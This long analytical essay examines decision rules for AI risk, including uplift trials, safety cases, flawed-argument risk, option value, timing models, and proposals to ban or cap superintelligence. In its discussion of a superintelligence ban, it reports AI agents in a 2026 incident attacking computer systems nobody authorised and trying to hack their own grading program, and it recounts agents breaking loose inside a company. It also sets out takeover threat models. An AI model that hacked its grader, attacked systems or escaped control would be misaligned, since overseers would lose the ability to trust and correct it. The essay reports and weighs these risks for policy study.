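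The trial gives some evidence against a very large effect on novices, but it can't rule out a moderate one on the full sequence. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Far fewer people succeeded in either group, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants also received a laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. But many participants were unskilled at getting help from a model, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for it to examine.

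One of the models in the trial was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released under ASL-3 safeguards. The trial was too likely to miss a real effect to settle whether that decision was too cautious, even if Anthropic had been able to wait for the result.

By the time the results appeared in February 2026, newer models had superseded the ones in the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as an estimate of the worst case, partly because models and people's skill in using them keep improving. A rule that relies on such trials therefore also needs an argument for extending an old result to a new model.

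### Safety cases

A safety case sets out such an argument. It starts with a main claim, for example that a model will not help novices make a biological weapon. Its writers divide this into smaller claims, such as that the model lacks certain knowledge, that classifiers block dangerous requests, and that monitors catch the requests that get through. They support each one with evidence and explain why the evidence is good enough. Reviewers can look for weak steps in the argument and for routes to harm that the writers missed.

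Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and other industries with dangerous equipment followed. Safety cases suit systems for which nobody can write a complete list of required tests, because the developer has to explain why this system is safe.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), safety researchers at the University of York, argue that AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" but little of the method behind it. In older industries, engineers begin a safety case at the start of development and keep revising it until they retire the system. Most of the AI safety cases the researchers examined focus on whether to release a finished model, and rely heavily on tests that found no dangerous behaviour. Aircraft makers also test their engines, but their main argument for safety is that careful decisions throughout the design made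 a crash unlikely.

Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to treat training as part of the safety case. For example, a developer might remove dangerous material from the training data, or consider whether people will still be able to follow a new kind of model's reasoning before building it. They also criticise safety cases that attach a test result to a claim without explaining why the result supports the claim.

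Their criticism is convincing where a developer knows which decision reduces which danger, and leaving out dangerous biological data is a fairly clear example. It is less helpful for misalignment, because nobody has a reliable account of which training choices produce which aims. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about the methods nuclear and aerospace engineers use to calculate risk, which assume that most of the ways a system might fail can be listed. General-purpose models, however, work in open-ended settings, and their errors can be hard to notice.

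Writing an argument for safety can also bias its writers towards a favourable conclusion. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has objected to safety cases for this reason and would rather companies focus on collecting evidence. Safety engineers similarly worry about "paper safety", in which a document merely ratifies a decision someone has already made. An outside reviewer who can block the decision would reduce this danger, but none of the three leading companies' policies provides for one.

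### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even an honest and careful argument may contain a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg examined what follows from this in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Their main example was the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared might destroy the Earth. Physicists had produced arguments that the risk was extremely small. Ord and colleagues pointed out that such a figure is the probability of disaster only if the argument is sound. The total risk is:

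risk = P(harm if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(harm if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a billion. There is a 0.1% chance that it contains a serious flaw, and if it does, the chance of disaster is 1%. Then:

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

The risk is about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the claimed figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so making the original argument more precise does almost nothing:

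| Claimed risk | Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed | Total risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 1% | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 1% | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.01% | 1% | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 1 in a million | About 1 in 500 million |

The last row matters because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. If someone refutes a proof that a garden shed won't explode, the shed is still very unlikely to explode. The risk if the argument is flawed is the risk a person would assign without it, and people disagree enormously about this for advanced AI. Two people could accept the same safety case, agree on how likely it is to contain a mistake, and still have estimates of the remaining risk that differ by a factor of thousands.

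Littlewood and Strigini describe a harsher version for software, in which the assessor treats the system as failing whenever a key assumption is false. A 0.1% chance of a false assumption then means a 0.1% chance of failure. This is sensible when nobody can say what would happen if the assumption were false, but it makes very low targets for the probability of failure almost impossible to meet.

Estimating the chance of a flaw is also hard. Ord and colleagues considered how often journals retract scientific papers, but this is a rough guide at best because many mistakes never lead to a retraction. A second argument can help if it relies on different assumptions. If two arguments each have an independent 0.1% chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. For the collider, physicists could add that cosmic rays have been striking the Earth and other bodies for billions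 of years, often with more energy than the machine produces. This argument relies on a long natural record rather than a theory of exotic particles, but advanced AI has no comparable record.

### Two calculations about nuclear explosions

The builders of the first atomic bomb had to rely on this kind of argument. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. If fusion then released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. A safe small-scale test could not show whether this would happen, because only a nuclear bomb would produce the necessary heat.

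Hans Bethe, another physicist at the meeting, soon found reasons to think ignition was practically impossible, and later calculations supported him. Hot air would radiate energy away faster than fusion could supply it. The project's leaders relied on this theory when they went ahead and exploded the first bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), a year after that test. They found that energy losses exceeded gains at any temperature the air might reach, even under assumptions that favoured ignition. They still recommended more work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

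The decision may have included a numerical limit on risk. The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, had told her he would have stopped if the chance of destroying the Earth was more than about three in a million. Bethe later disputed that anyone had calculated such a probability. By the 3/n rule, showing through tests that the risk was below Compton's limit would have taken a million explosions.

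The physicists were right about the atmosphere, but a related theory failed nine years later. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but it produced 15. Most of the lithium in its fuel was lithium-7, which they thought would contribute almost nothing, but fast neutrons split it and produced tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died that September.

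Two cases are too few to estimate an error rate. The calculations also differed, since physicists needed only to show that one quantity was larger than another to rule out igniting the atmosphere, but had to predict an exact yield for Castle Bravo. When an argument leaves a wide margin, its conclusion can still be correct despite many mistakes. Still, experts in the same field made both calculations, and rechecking the arithmetic for Castle Bravo would not have revealed the reaction that the designers had left out.

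### What a formal proof covers

A formal proof avoids the 3/n limit because it covers every permitted input. Someone describes a program and a property it should have in precise mathematical terms. A person or an AI system then proves step by step that the program, as described, has the property, and a small program called a proof checker confirms each step.

Until recently, formal verification took so much expert work that few people did it. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after repairing bugs. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give nearly complete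 assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems yet existed. AI has made that judgement out of date for narrow security properties.

Each of these proofs covers only the property and conditions that it states. One result shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size when run in a single thread. It does not rule out wrong answers or crashes on larger inputs. Such proofs could make AI safer by strengthening the software around a model, such as the code that restricts its internet access, but they would not stop an employee from giving the model the wrong permissions.

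Proving something useful about the model itself is much harder, because nobody can write "will not help make a weapon" as a mathematical property of billions of weights. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way around this with three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
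- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it does not

The verifier could check each plan before the AI system carries it out and block any plan that lacks a proof, without analyzing the system's weights. For example, the specification for a system that controls a power grid might require voltages to stay within set limits, and engineers already have good equations for how voltages respond.

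Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the most serious dangers have no such equations. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require a reliable mathematical model of the human body and detailed data about real bodies, and he doubts that AI will supply these soon. Supporters can answer that a world model can be incomplete, as long as it allows for uncertainty and errs on the side of caution, so that the verifier rejects any action it cannot show to be safe. That could work for the grid, but in medicine or politics it might mean rejecting nearly every useful action.

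In the formula of Ord and colleagues, a checked proof brings one term, the risk if the argument is sound, almost to zero. The term for the risk if the argument is unsound remains, because the world model may be wrong. A proof checker would have accepted a correct derivation of Castle Bravo's predicted yield of 6 megatons from a world model in which lithium-7 was wrongly treated as inert.

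## How should a rule weigh building too early against waiting too long?

Even the best tests and arguments leave some probability of failure. Whether it is low enough depends on what people stand to gain and lose. Call the benefit of success B, the loss from failure L and the probability of failure p. Compared with never building, the expected gain from building is:

(1 − p) × B − p × L

This is above zero when:

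p < B / (B + L)

If success brings 100 and failure costs 1,000, people should build when the probability of failure is below 100/1,100, or about 9%.

The real choice is more often between building now and building later. Suppose a delay costs D and lowers the probability of failure from p0 to p1. Waiting is then worthwhile when:

(p0 − p1) × L > D

Strictly, B + L should replace L here, because preventing a failure also gains the benefit of success. The difference is small when the loss from failure is much larger than the benefit of success.

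Take p0 = 2%, p1 = 1%, L = 1,000 and D = 5. Waiting avoids an expected loss of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 and costs 5, so people should wait. Yet a 2% risk is well below the 9% cut-off, so a rule that ignored the option of waiting would let them build at once. Changing one part of the example at a time gives:

| Change | Expected loss avoided | Cost of delay | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | 5 | Wait |
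| p0 is 1.5% | 5 | 5 | Equal |
| p1 is 1.8% | 2 | 5 | Build |
| p0 is 5% and p1 is 4% | 10 | 5 | Wait |
| L is 100 | 1 | 5 | Build |
| L is 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 5 | Wait |
| D is 20 | 10 | 20 | Build |

The answer is most sensitive to p0. Lowering p0 by a quarter removes the advantage of waiting, whereas L would have to halve or D double to do the same. In practice L often matters more, because people's estimates of how bad a catastrophe would be can differ by a factor of thousands. But if a delay would not reduce the risk, even an enormous L gives no reason to wait.

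People can apply the same test again after the delay. If each further year halves the risk, waiting a second year avoids a loss of 5, and waiting a third avoids only 2.5. They should therefore build after one or two years, when the remaining risk is 1% or 0.5%.

### The best error rate for a drug trial

Medicine is one of the few fields where researchers have quantified both errors. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated the false-positive rate that would do patients the least harm for each of 25 deadly diseases. The usual rate is 2.5%, but the best rate was 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

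An earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo's *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015), sets out the steps. They measured the harm of rejecting a working drug by the severity of the disease:

severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people with the disease)

The analysis scores the harm of rejecting a working drug at 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer, counting years more heavily when the disability is worse. It sets the harm of approving a useless drug with side effects at 0.07 for every disease, based on US data about injuries from medical treatment. Rejecting a working drug for pancreatic cancer is therefore about ten times as bad as approving a useless one.

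The best pancreatic cancer trial in their calculation has 1,027 patients in each group. A working drug would score about 2.8 standard errors on average, and a useless one would score zero. If approving a useless drug were as bad as rejecting a working one, the best pass mark would be halfway, at 1.4. Because rejecting a working drug is ten times worse, the pass mark falls to about 0.6, which a useless drug reaches by luck 27.9% of the time.

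| Disease | Severity | Patients per group | Best false-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 1,373 | 14.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 1,845 | 5.1% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2,087 | 2.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an advocacy article, cited this research to argue that the FDA is "far too conservative". That is only half of the result, because by the same calculation the usual standard is too loose for diabetes, breast cancer and prostate cancer, which affect far more people than pancreatic cancer does.

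The results also depend heavily on the assumption that half of all candidate drugs work. If 60% of pancreatic cancer drugs worked, the best false-positive rate would be 51.2%, so a useless drug would pass more often than not. If only 10% worked and the trial stayed the same size, the formula would give about 8.5%.

A looser standard can also change which drugs companies test. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) considers a $10 million trial that a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing. A company that tests a drug it knows to be useless loses $5 million on average if approval is worth $100 million, but gains $40 million if approval is worth $1 billion. With 20 useless drugs for every working one, 56% of approved drugs would then be useless.

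At a false-positive rate of 27.9%, a company could expect to profit from testing a useless drug if approval was worth more than 3.6 times the cost of the trial. At 2.5%, approval would have to be worth more than 40 times the cost. Companies rarely know that a drug is useless, but they often know more than the regulator.

But if the standard is strict, companies may never test a working drug that would earn little. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, included this loss in their model and let companies choose the size of their trials. Using data from three drug markets, they found that the common 5% threshold suited drugs with typical revenues. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) also models companies' incentives and finds a case for loosening the FDA's threshold in one of the situations it examines. The incentive problem is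 therefore a reason to consider revenues as well as severity when setting the threshold, but it does not always favour a stricter one.

### Steps that nobody can undo

Waiting can help even if it doesn't make a technology safer, because people may learn whether it is dangerous. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out what this means for irreversible decisions. A government that leaves a valley alone this year can still build a dam there next year, but once it floods the valley, it cannot restore it. The value of keeping a choice open until more information arrives is called option value.

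Suppose a project would bring 100 if it is safe and lose 300 if it is not, and there is a 20% chance that it is unsafe. The simple cut-off is 100/400, or 25%, so the project passes. Building now has an expected value of:

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20

Now suppose that a year's study would cost 10 and show for certain whether the project is safe. People would then build only if it was:

0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70

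Waiting is much better. Building now would beat waiting only if p × 300 were less than 10, which means a risk below 3.3%. The chance to learn from the study lowers the acceptable risk from 25% to 3.3%.

Irreversibility is essential to this result. If people could build now, discover any danger and undo the project for a total loss of 20, the expected value would be:

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 20 = 76

It would then be slightly better to build and find out.

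The argument for waiting also depends on people being able to learn without building, but some safety knowledge comes only from the real thing, as it did with TGN1412. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this case for AI in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he expects a "safety windfall" once a highly capable system exists. Researchers could then look for failures in that system while slowly increasing its abilities, and use it to speed up their own work. Before that, they have to study weaker systems and guess which findings will carry over.

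A small version can sometimes supply the knowledge. In the example, a pilot at a tenth of full size would bring 10 or lose 30, and people would build the rest only if it went well:

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 90 = 74

Building a small version first is better than either more study or building everything at once. Researchers give a new drug to one volunteer first for the same reason. But this approach works only if the small version reveals the danger and any failure stays small. A pilot with a weak AI model may not reveal the danger, because the model may be safe only because it is weak. A strong model may be able to do full-scale damage during the pilot.

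### Numerical limits

Some regulators limit how far benefits can justify a risk. British nuclear regulation treats a yearly risk above one in 10,000 as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the safety gained. So they must make some improvements even when D is larger than (p0 − p1) × L. Khlaaf and Myers West note that Starr proposed the same upper limit of one in 10,000 for nuclear power because it was about the risk that people accept in everyday life.

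Limits in different fields are hard to compare because they use different measures of risk. The nuclear figures apply to the risk to one person over a year, the US aviation limit to catastrophic failures per flight-hour, and the target for ordinary buildings to the failure of part of a structure per year.

The distinction between individual risk and societal risk (the chance of an event that kills many people) is especially important for AI. If each of 8 billion people faced a separate one-in-a-million risk of death every year, about 8,000 would die each year. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of human extinction would expose each person to the same risk and cause the same number of deaths on average. But it would also put every future generation at risk, and if extinction happened, nobody would be left to correct the mistake. A limit on individual risk therefore can't settle how much risk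 of extinction to accept.

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) want AI developers and governments to set thresholds for risk itself as well as for capabilities. They recommend estimating how likely and how severe each harm would be, leaving a margin for error, and choosing the thresholds with people outside the industry. They prefer "good, not perfect" thresholds now to better ones after a disaster, but they leave it to others to decide what those thresholds should be.

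They also acknowledge the main objection, which is that estimates for rare or new kinds of catastrophe depend on debatable assumptions and tend to span a very wide range. If credible estimates of the yearly chance of a catastrophe ran from one in a million to one in 100, one assessor could call a model broadly acceptable under the British limits and another could call it unacceptable. A numerical limit would give great power to whoever chose the estimate, and a company with a product to sell would have a reason to choose a low one.

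People can still use numbers to check a decision by working out which assumptions would justify it. Montazerhodjat and Lo did this for drug trials. They found that the conventional 2.5% false-positive rate, in a trial with a 90% chance of detecting a working drug, would be ideal for a disease with a severity of 0.02 and about 17,500 patients. Few would accept those figures for pancreatic cancer. The same check works for a company that refuses a delay that would lose 5 units of value but cut its risk of failure from 2% to 1%. The company is acting as if failure would lose less than 500 units. Others can dispute that figure even if nobody can say exactly how likely failure is.

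### Growth against the risk of extinction

The economist Charles Jones has modelled a society that decides how long to keep using a dangerous but productive AI. In Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a fixed yearly chance of causing human extinction. Society should continue as long as:

v < g / δ

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for the average American, based on $250,000 for a year of life and $40,000 of consumption.

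With a yearly risk of 1%, g/δ is 10, so society should use the AI. As people become richer, each extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so v rises. They should stop when v reaches 10. How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number for risk aversion:

| Risk aversion | Years of use | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
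| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | 55 times the original | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

With a yearly risk of 2%, g/δ is only 5, and society should stop at once in all three cases. The recommendation changes at a risk of about 1.7%. Jones calls the two risk figures "completely made up", and nobody can currently tell a 1% risk from a 2% one, so the model is a poor way to make the decision. But it does show that the promise of great wealth is a weak reason to risk extinction if people soon have enough.

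Jones counters this cautious result by arguing that even highly risk-averse people might accept a large risk if AI also cured diseases and lengthened lives. Extra years of life do not lose their value as quickly as extra consumption does.

Poorer people would also accept more risk for growth. At a risk aversion of 1, someone who consumes a tenth as much as the average American has a v of about 3.7, so they would want to continue even at a yearly risk of 2%. But extinction would kill everyone, including people who would have refused the gamble.

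The basic model also does not include the option of making AI safer before using it. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* by adding the option to pause. A correction in August 2025 fixed an error in the code, and in the corrected results pausing is the best choice in some cases where the original results did not show this.

### Gradual adoption

In Jones's model society either uses AI or stops. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, instead let AI spread through the economy one sector at a time. Nobody knows at first whether it will turn out to have many harmful uses. If it does, some sectors can return to the old technology, but others are stuck with the new one. A sector should adopt AI when:

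extra output now > chance of disaster × chance of getting stuck × lasting loss

The estimated chance of a disaster in the near future falls with each year that passes without one. Suppose people initially think there is a 50% chance that AI is of the disastrous kind, and that such a disaster would occur at a rate of 10% a year. After ten years without one, they should lower the 50% to about 27%, and after 20 years to about 12%. The best plan is therefore to start in the sectors where the damage would be smallest and to speed up only when a disaster looks unlikely.

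Surprisingly, faster improvement in a technology can justify adopting it more slowly if the damage would be large. A more capable AI does more harm when people misuse it. Faster growth also makes the distant future so rich that the loss from a short delay is small by comparison.

In the model, unregulated companies adopt AI too quickly because other people bear part of the damage. If regulators cannot set a separate tax for each sector, they can still improve outcomes by banning AI in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

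These results assume that people learn at the same speed no matter how many sectors use AI. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. That seems reasonable for disinformation, which a few cases can reveal. But if a danger appears only when many companies rely on AI, adopting AI slowly also slows learning, and years without incident are weaker evidence of safety.

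The model also assumes that a disaster spares sectors that have not adopted AI. This fits a technology that harms schools or newspapers, but a misaligned system that escaped from one company could harm the whole economy. Keeping AI out of hospitals would then do little to protect them.

### The people who die while others wait

Bostrom compares developing AI that far surpasses people to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise kill the patient. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If such an AI cured ageing, and everyone faced only the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it at once would increase life expectancy if:

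(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any p below 97%, which is B/(B + L) with a benefit B of 1,360 years and a loss L of 40 years. If AI added only 20 years, the cut-off would be 20/60, or 33%.

Bostrom then lets safety research reduce the risk over time. In the simplest version, another year of waiting is worthwhile if it lowers p by more than about:

m × (1 − p)

where m is the yearly chance that a person dies before the launch. Bostrom sets m at 1 in 40, so if the risk is now 20%, it would have to fall by about 2 percentage points in a year. Very slow safety progress fails this test from the start, and very fast progress soon uses up the gains, so both favour an early launch. The best delay is usually less than ten years unless the starting risk is very high and progress is slow.

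The safety windfall changes when people should wait. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, they should pause for months or a few years after building a capable system but before releasing it widely. In some, they should also speed up development to reach that stage sooner.

The yearly death rate in this model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. A constant yearly risk of 1 in 40 fits an average of 40 remaining years, but most deaths come late in life. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 1 in 130 people. At that rate, a risk of 20% would have to fall by only about 0.6 percentage points in a year to justify waiting.

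A larger objection is that the model counts only people who are already alive. Bostrom notes that when his 2003 work counted future generations, it reached a very different conclusion, that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely. If future generations made extinction 1,000 times worse and the harm from delay stayed the same, cutting the risk of extinction by 0.0006 percentage points would justify the delay.

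One critic in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* called the calculation technically correct but nearly irrelevant to policy, because it assumes away most moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the paper's view on its own, but that it could be part of a fuller one. This is a fair defence, but it means that nobody should use 97% as a limit in a real decision rule.

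How much risk seems acceptable also depends on who decides. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, but that people who care mainly about their own survival would accept more. Bostrom similarly finds that old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch than young, comfortable people.

Bostrom also lists ways a pause could go wrong in practice. If it came too early, people might see it as pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Work might move to less careful countries or into military programmes. Computers and methods would keep improving during the pause, so AI could advance very suddenly when it ended. In the waiting formula, each of these problems either raises D or leaves p1 higher than planners hoped. They are reasons to design a pause carefully, but they don't show that continuing is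 safer.

When Bostrom adds safety tests to the model, the best plan no longer has a fixed launch date. The plan is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. The model's hypothetical tests can separate a terrible system from a fairly safe one, but they can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. They help only if the people in charge are willing and able to delay when the results are bad.

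## What rules have been proposed for AI that surpasses people?

Superintelligence is AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks. People disagree too much about its risks to settle on the numbers a timing formula needs, so most proposed rules set conditions instead. The strictest rule is a ban, and the loosest would let companies proceed and correct problems as they appear.

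### Prohibition until scientists agree

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence. They would lift the ban only with strong public support and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control. More than 71,000 people have signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* calls them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety, including five Nobel laureates and prominent figures from the political left and right.

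The ban would apply only to superintelligence. The organisers say in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* that AI tools could still help solve major problems. If they are right, waiting means giving up only the extra benefits of superintelligence, which makes the ban easier to justify.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have made the best-known argument for such a ban. With several colleagues, they set out its main steps in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025): AI will not stop improving at the human level, a superintelligence will very probably pursue goals, and developers using anything like current methods will very probably give it the wrong ones. They expect the result to be human extinction.

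In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why they don't expect trial and error to prevent disaster from AI that surpasses people. Engineers survived the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge and learned to test later designs in wind tunnels. If an AI system strong enough to overpower humanity has the wrong goals, nobody will be able to try again. Developers can practise on weaker systems, but those systems cannot resist correction even when they might gain by it, so the tests don't reproduce the situation of the first system that can. Developers would therefore need a safety theory good enough to predict how that system will behave before they build it.

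Critics of this argument say that AI improves in steps, so smaller failures should come first and show developers what to fix. Both sides can cite the Hugging Face incident of 2026, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, so it was the kind of warning the critics expect.

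Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and hacking other companies in July. OpenAI disclosed this warning sign only at the end of July, and outsiders learned how serious it was in August. The first-attempt argument is strongest if dangerous abilities arrive suddenly or a system can hide its failures. It is weaker if abilities grow gradually and developers find the cause of each failure before they build something stronger.

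The signatories did not define "broad scientific consensus" or name anyone to declare it. If it meant nine in ten experts, slightly more than a tenth could keep the ban in place forever. If it meant two in three, the ban could end while a third still expected a disaster. Choosing the experts is also difficult, because many of the people who know frontier models best work for the companies that want to build superintelligence.

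Experts can also agree because they share a mistake, as they did about the expected yield of Castle Bravo. It might be better to ask them about particular claims, such as whether a training method reliably produces the intended aims and whether the theory behind it has correctly predicted the results of new experiments. The signatories, however, want agreement that superintelligence *will* be built safely, so even a safe method would not meet their condition if careless developers could ignore it.

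Public support is easier to measure. Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the organisers' polling found 64% of people agreed with the Statement and 5% supported the status quo. This is good evidence of support for waiting, but it can't show whether the public would later accept a particular system that scientists had judged safe.

The main objection to a ban is that it would not hold. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that stopping is infeasible and would give up great benefits. He also argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty so that a ban would hold. In their book, they suggest that nobody should be allowed to own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They add that a superintelligence with the wrong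 goals would kill its builders too, so every government has a selfish reason to sign.

That reason works only on governments that believe the danger is real. A limit on chips would also have to tighten over time, because better methods let developers do more with the same hardware.

### Limits that rise with safety

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a more gradual rule in November 2026. *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (Newton, 2026) had already reported that a cap on intelligence was a major topic in October at The Curve, a conference that brings together AI executives, officials and non-profit leaders.

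In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argue that human control is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far it surpasses people. AI companies would agree on a series of limits and have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. According to Constantin, the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

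The rule would put the burden of proof on the builder at every step, but it would not require a complete theory of superintelligence at the start. Because every company would face the same limits, a cautious one would also have less to fear from its rivals.

Such limits need a common yardstick, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model can predict unseen text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. If p₁ is the probability it gave to the first piece of text that actually came next, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on for n pieces, then:

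log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Perplexity is *e* raised to this power, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. If that probability is always one in two, the perplexity is 2.

Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the techniques companies use after pretraining mostly harness an intelligence that pretraining has already produced. He also published OpenAI's scores, although they show competitors where the company stands. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the scores of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that.

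This sevenfold acceleration is a reason to base limits on a measurement rather than a date. A company would take about four and a half years to lower its models' log-perplexity by 0.1 at the old rate, but less than eight months at the new one.

But nobody knows which score is dangerous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from later training. He quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which scores.

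Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in December 2026 by publishing his company's scores and offering to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he calls perplexity an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit:

- It ignores what models learn later through reinforcement learning, such as how to solve science problems and write code.
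- Companies could easily game it.
- A cap on it would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning.

A rough estimate exists of how much progress a cap would miss. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, studied models whose weights anyone can download. Models with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the best such models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same were true at the leading companies, progress that now takes a year would take:

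1 / 0.52 ≈ 1.9 years

A cap would then provide about 11 extra months, or 4 to 22 across the range. Ivanov treats this as the most a cap could achieve and is unsure whether the result carries over, since capped companies would put more effort into other kinds of training.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of gaming a perplexity limit. A company could train a very capable model never to write the letter Z. The model would give a probability of zero to any text containing a Z, and since −ln 0 is infinite, its perplexity would be infinite too. Auditors would spot this trick, but they might miss subtler ones or disagree about what counts as cheating.

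Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods that the cap stopped them from using. If someone then broke or loosened the cap, AI could improve very suddenly. They still favour a cap because it would give people more time and companies could agree to add other limits later. Pachocki proposed using perplexity alongside other measurements, so Kaplan's first objection is a reason to choose those other measurements carefully rather than drop the idea.

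OpenAI's proposal has a larger gap because Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

### Slowing down to learn

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Governments would need such tools to enforce almost any agreement to slow down.

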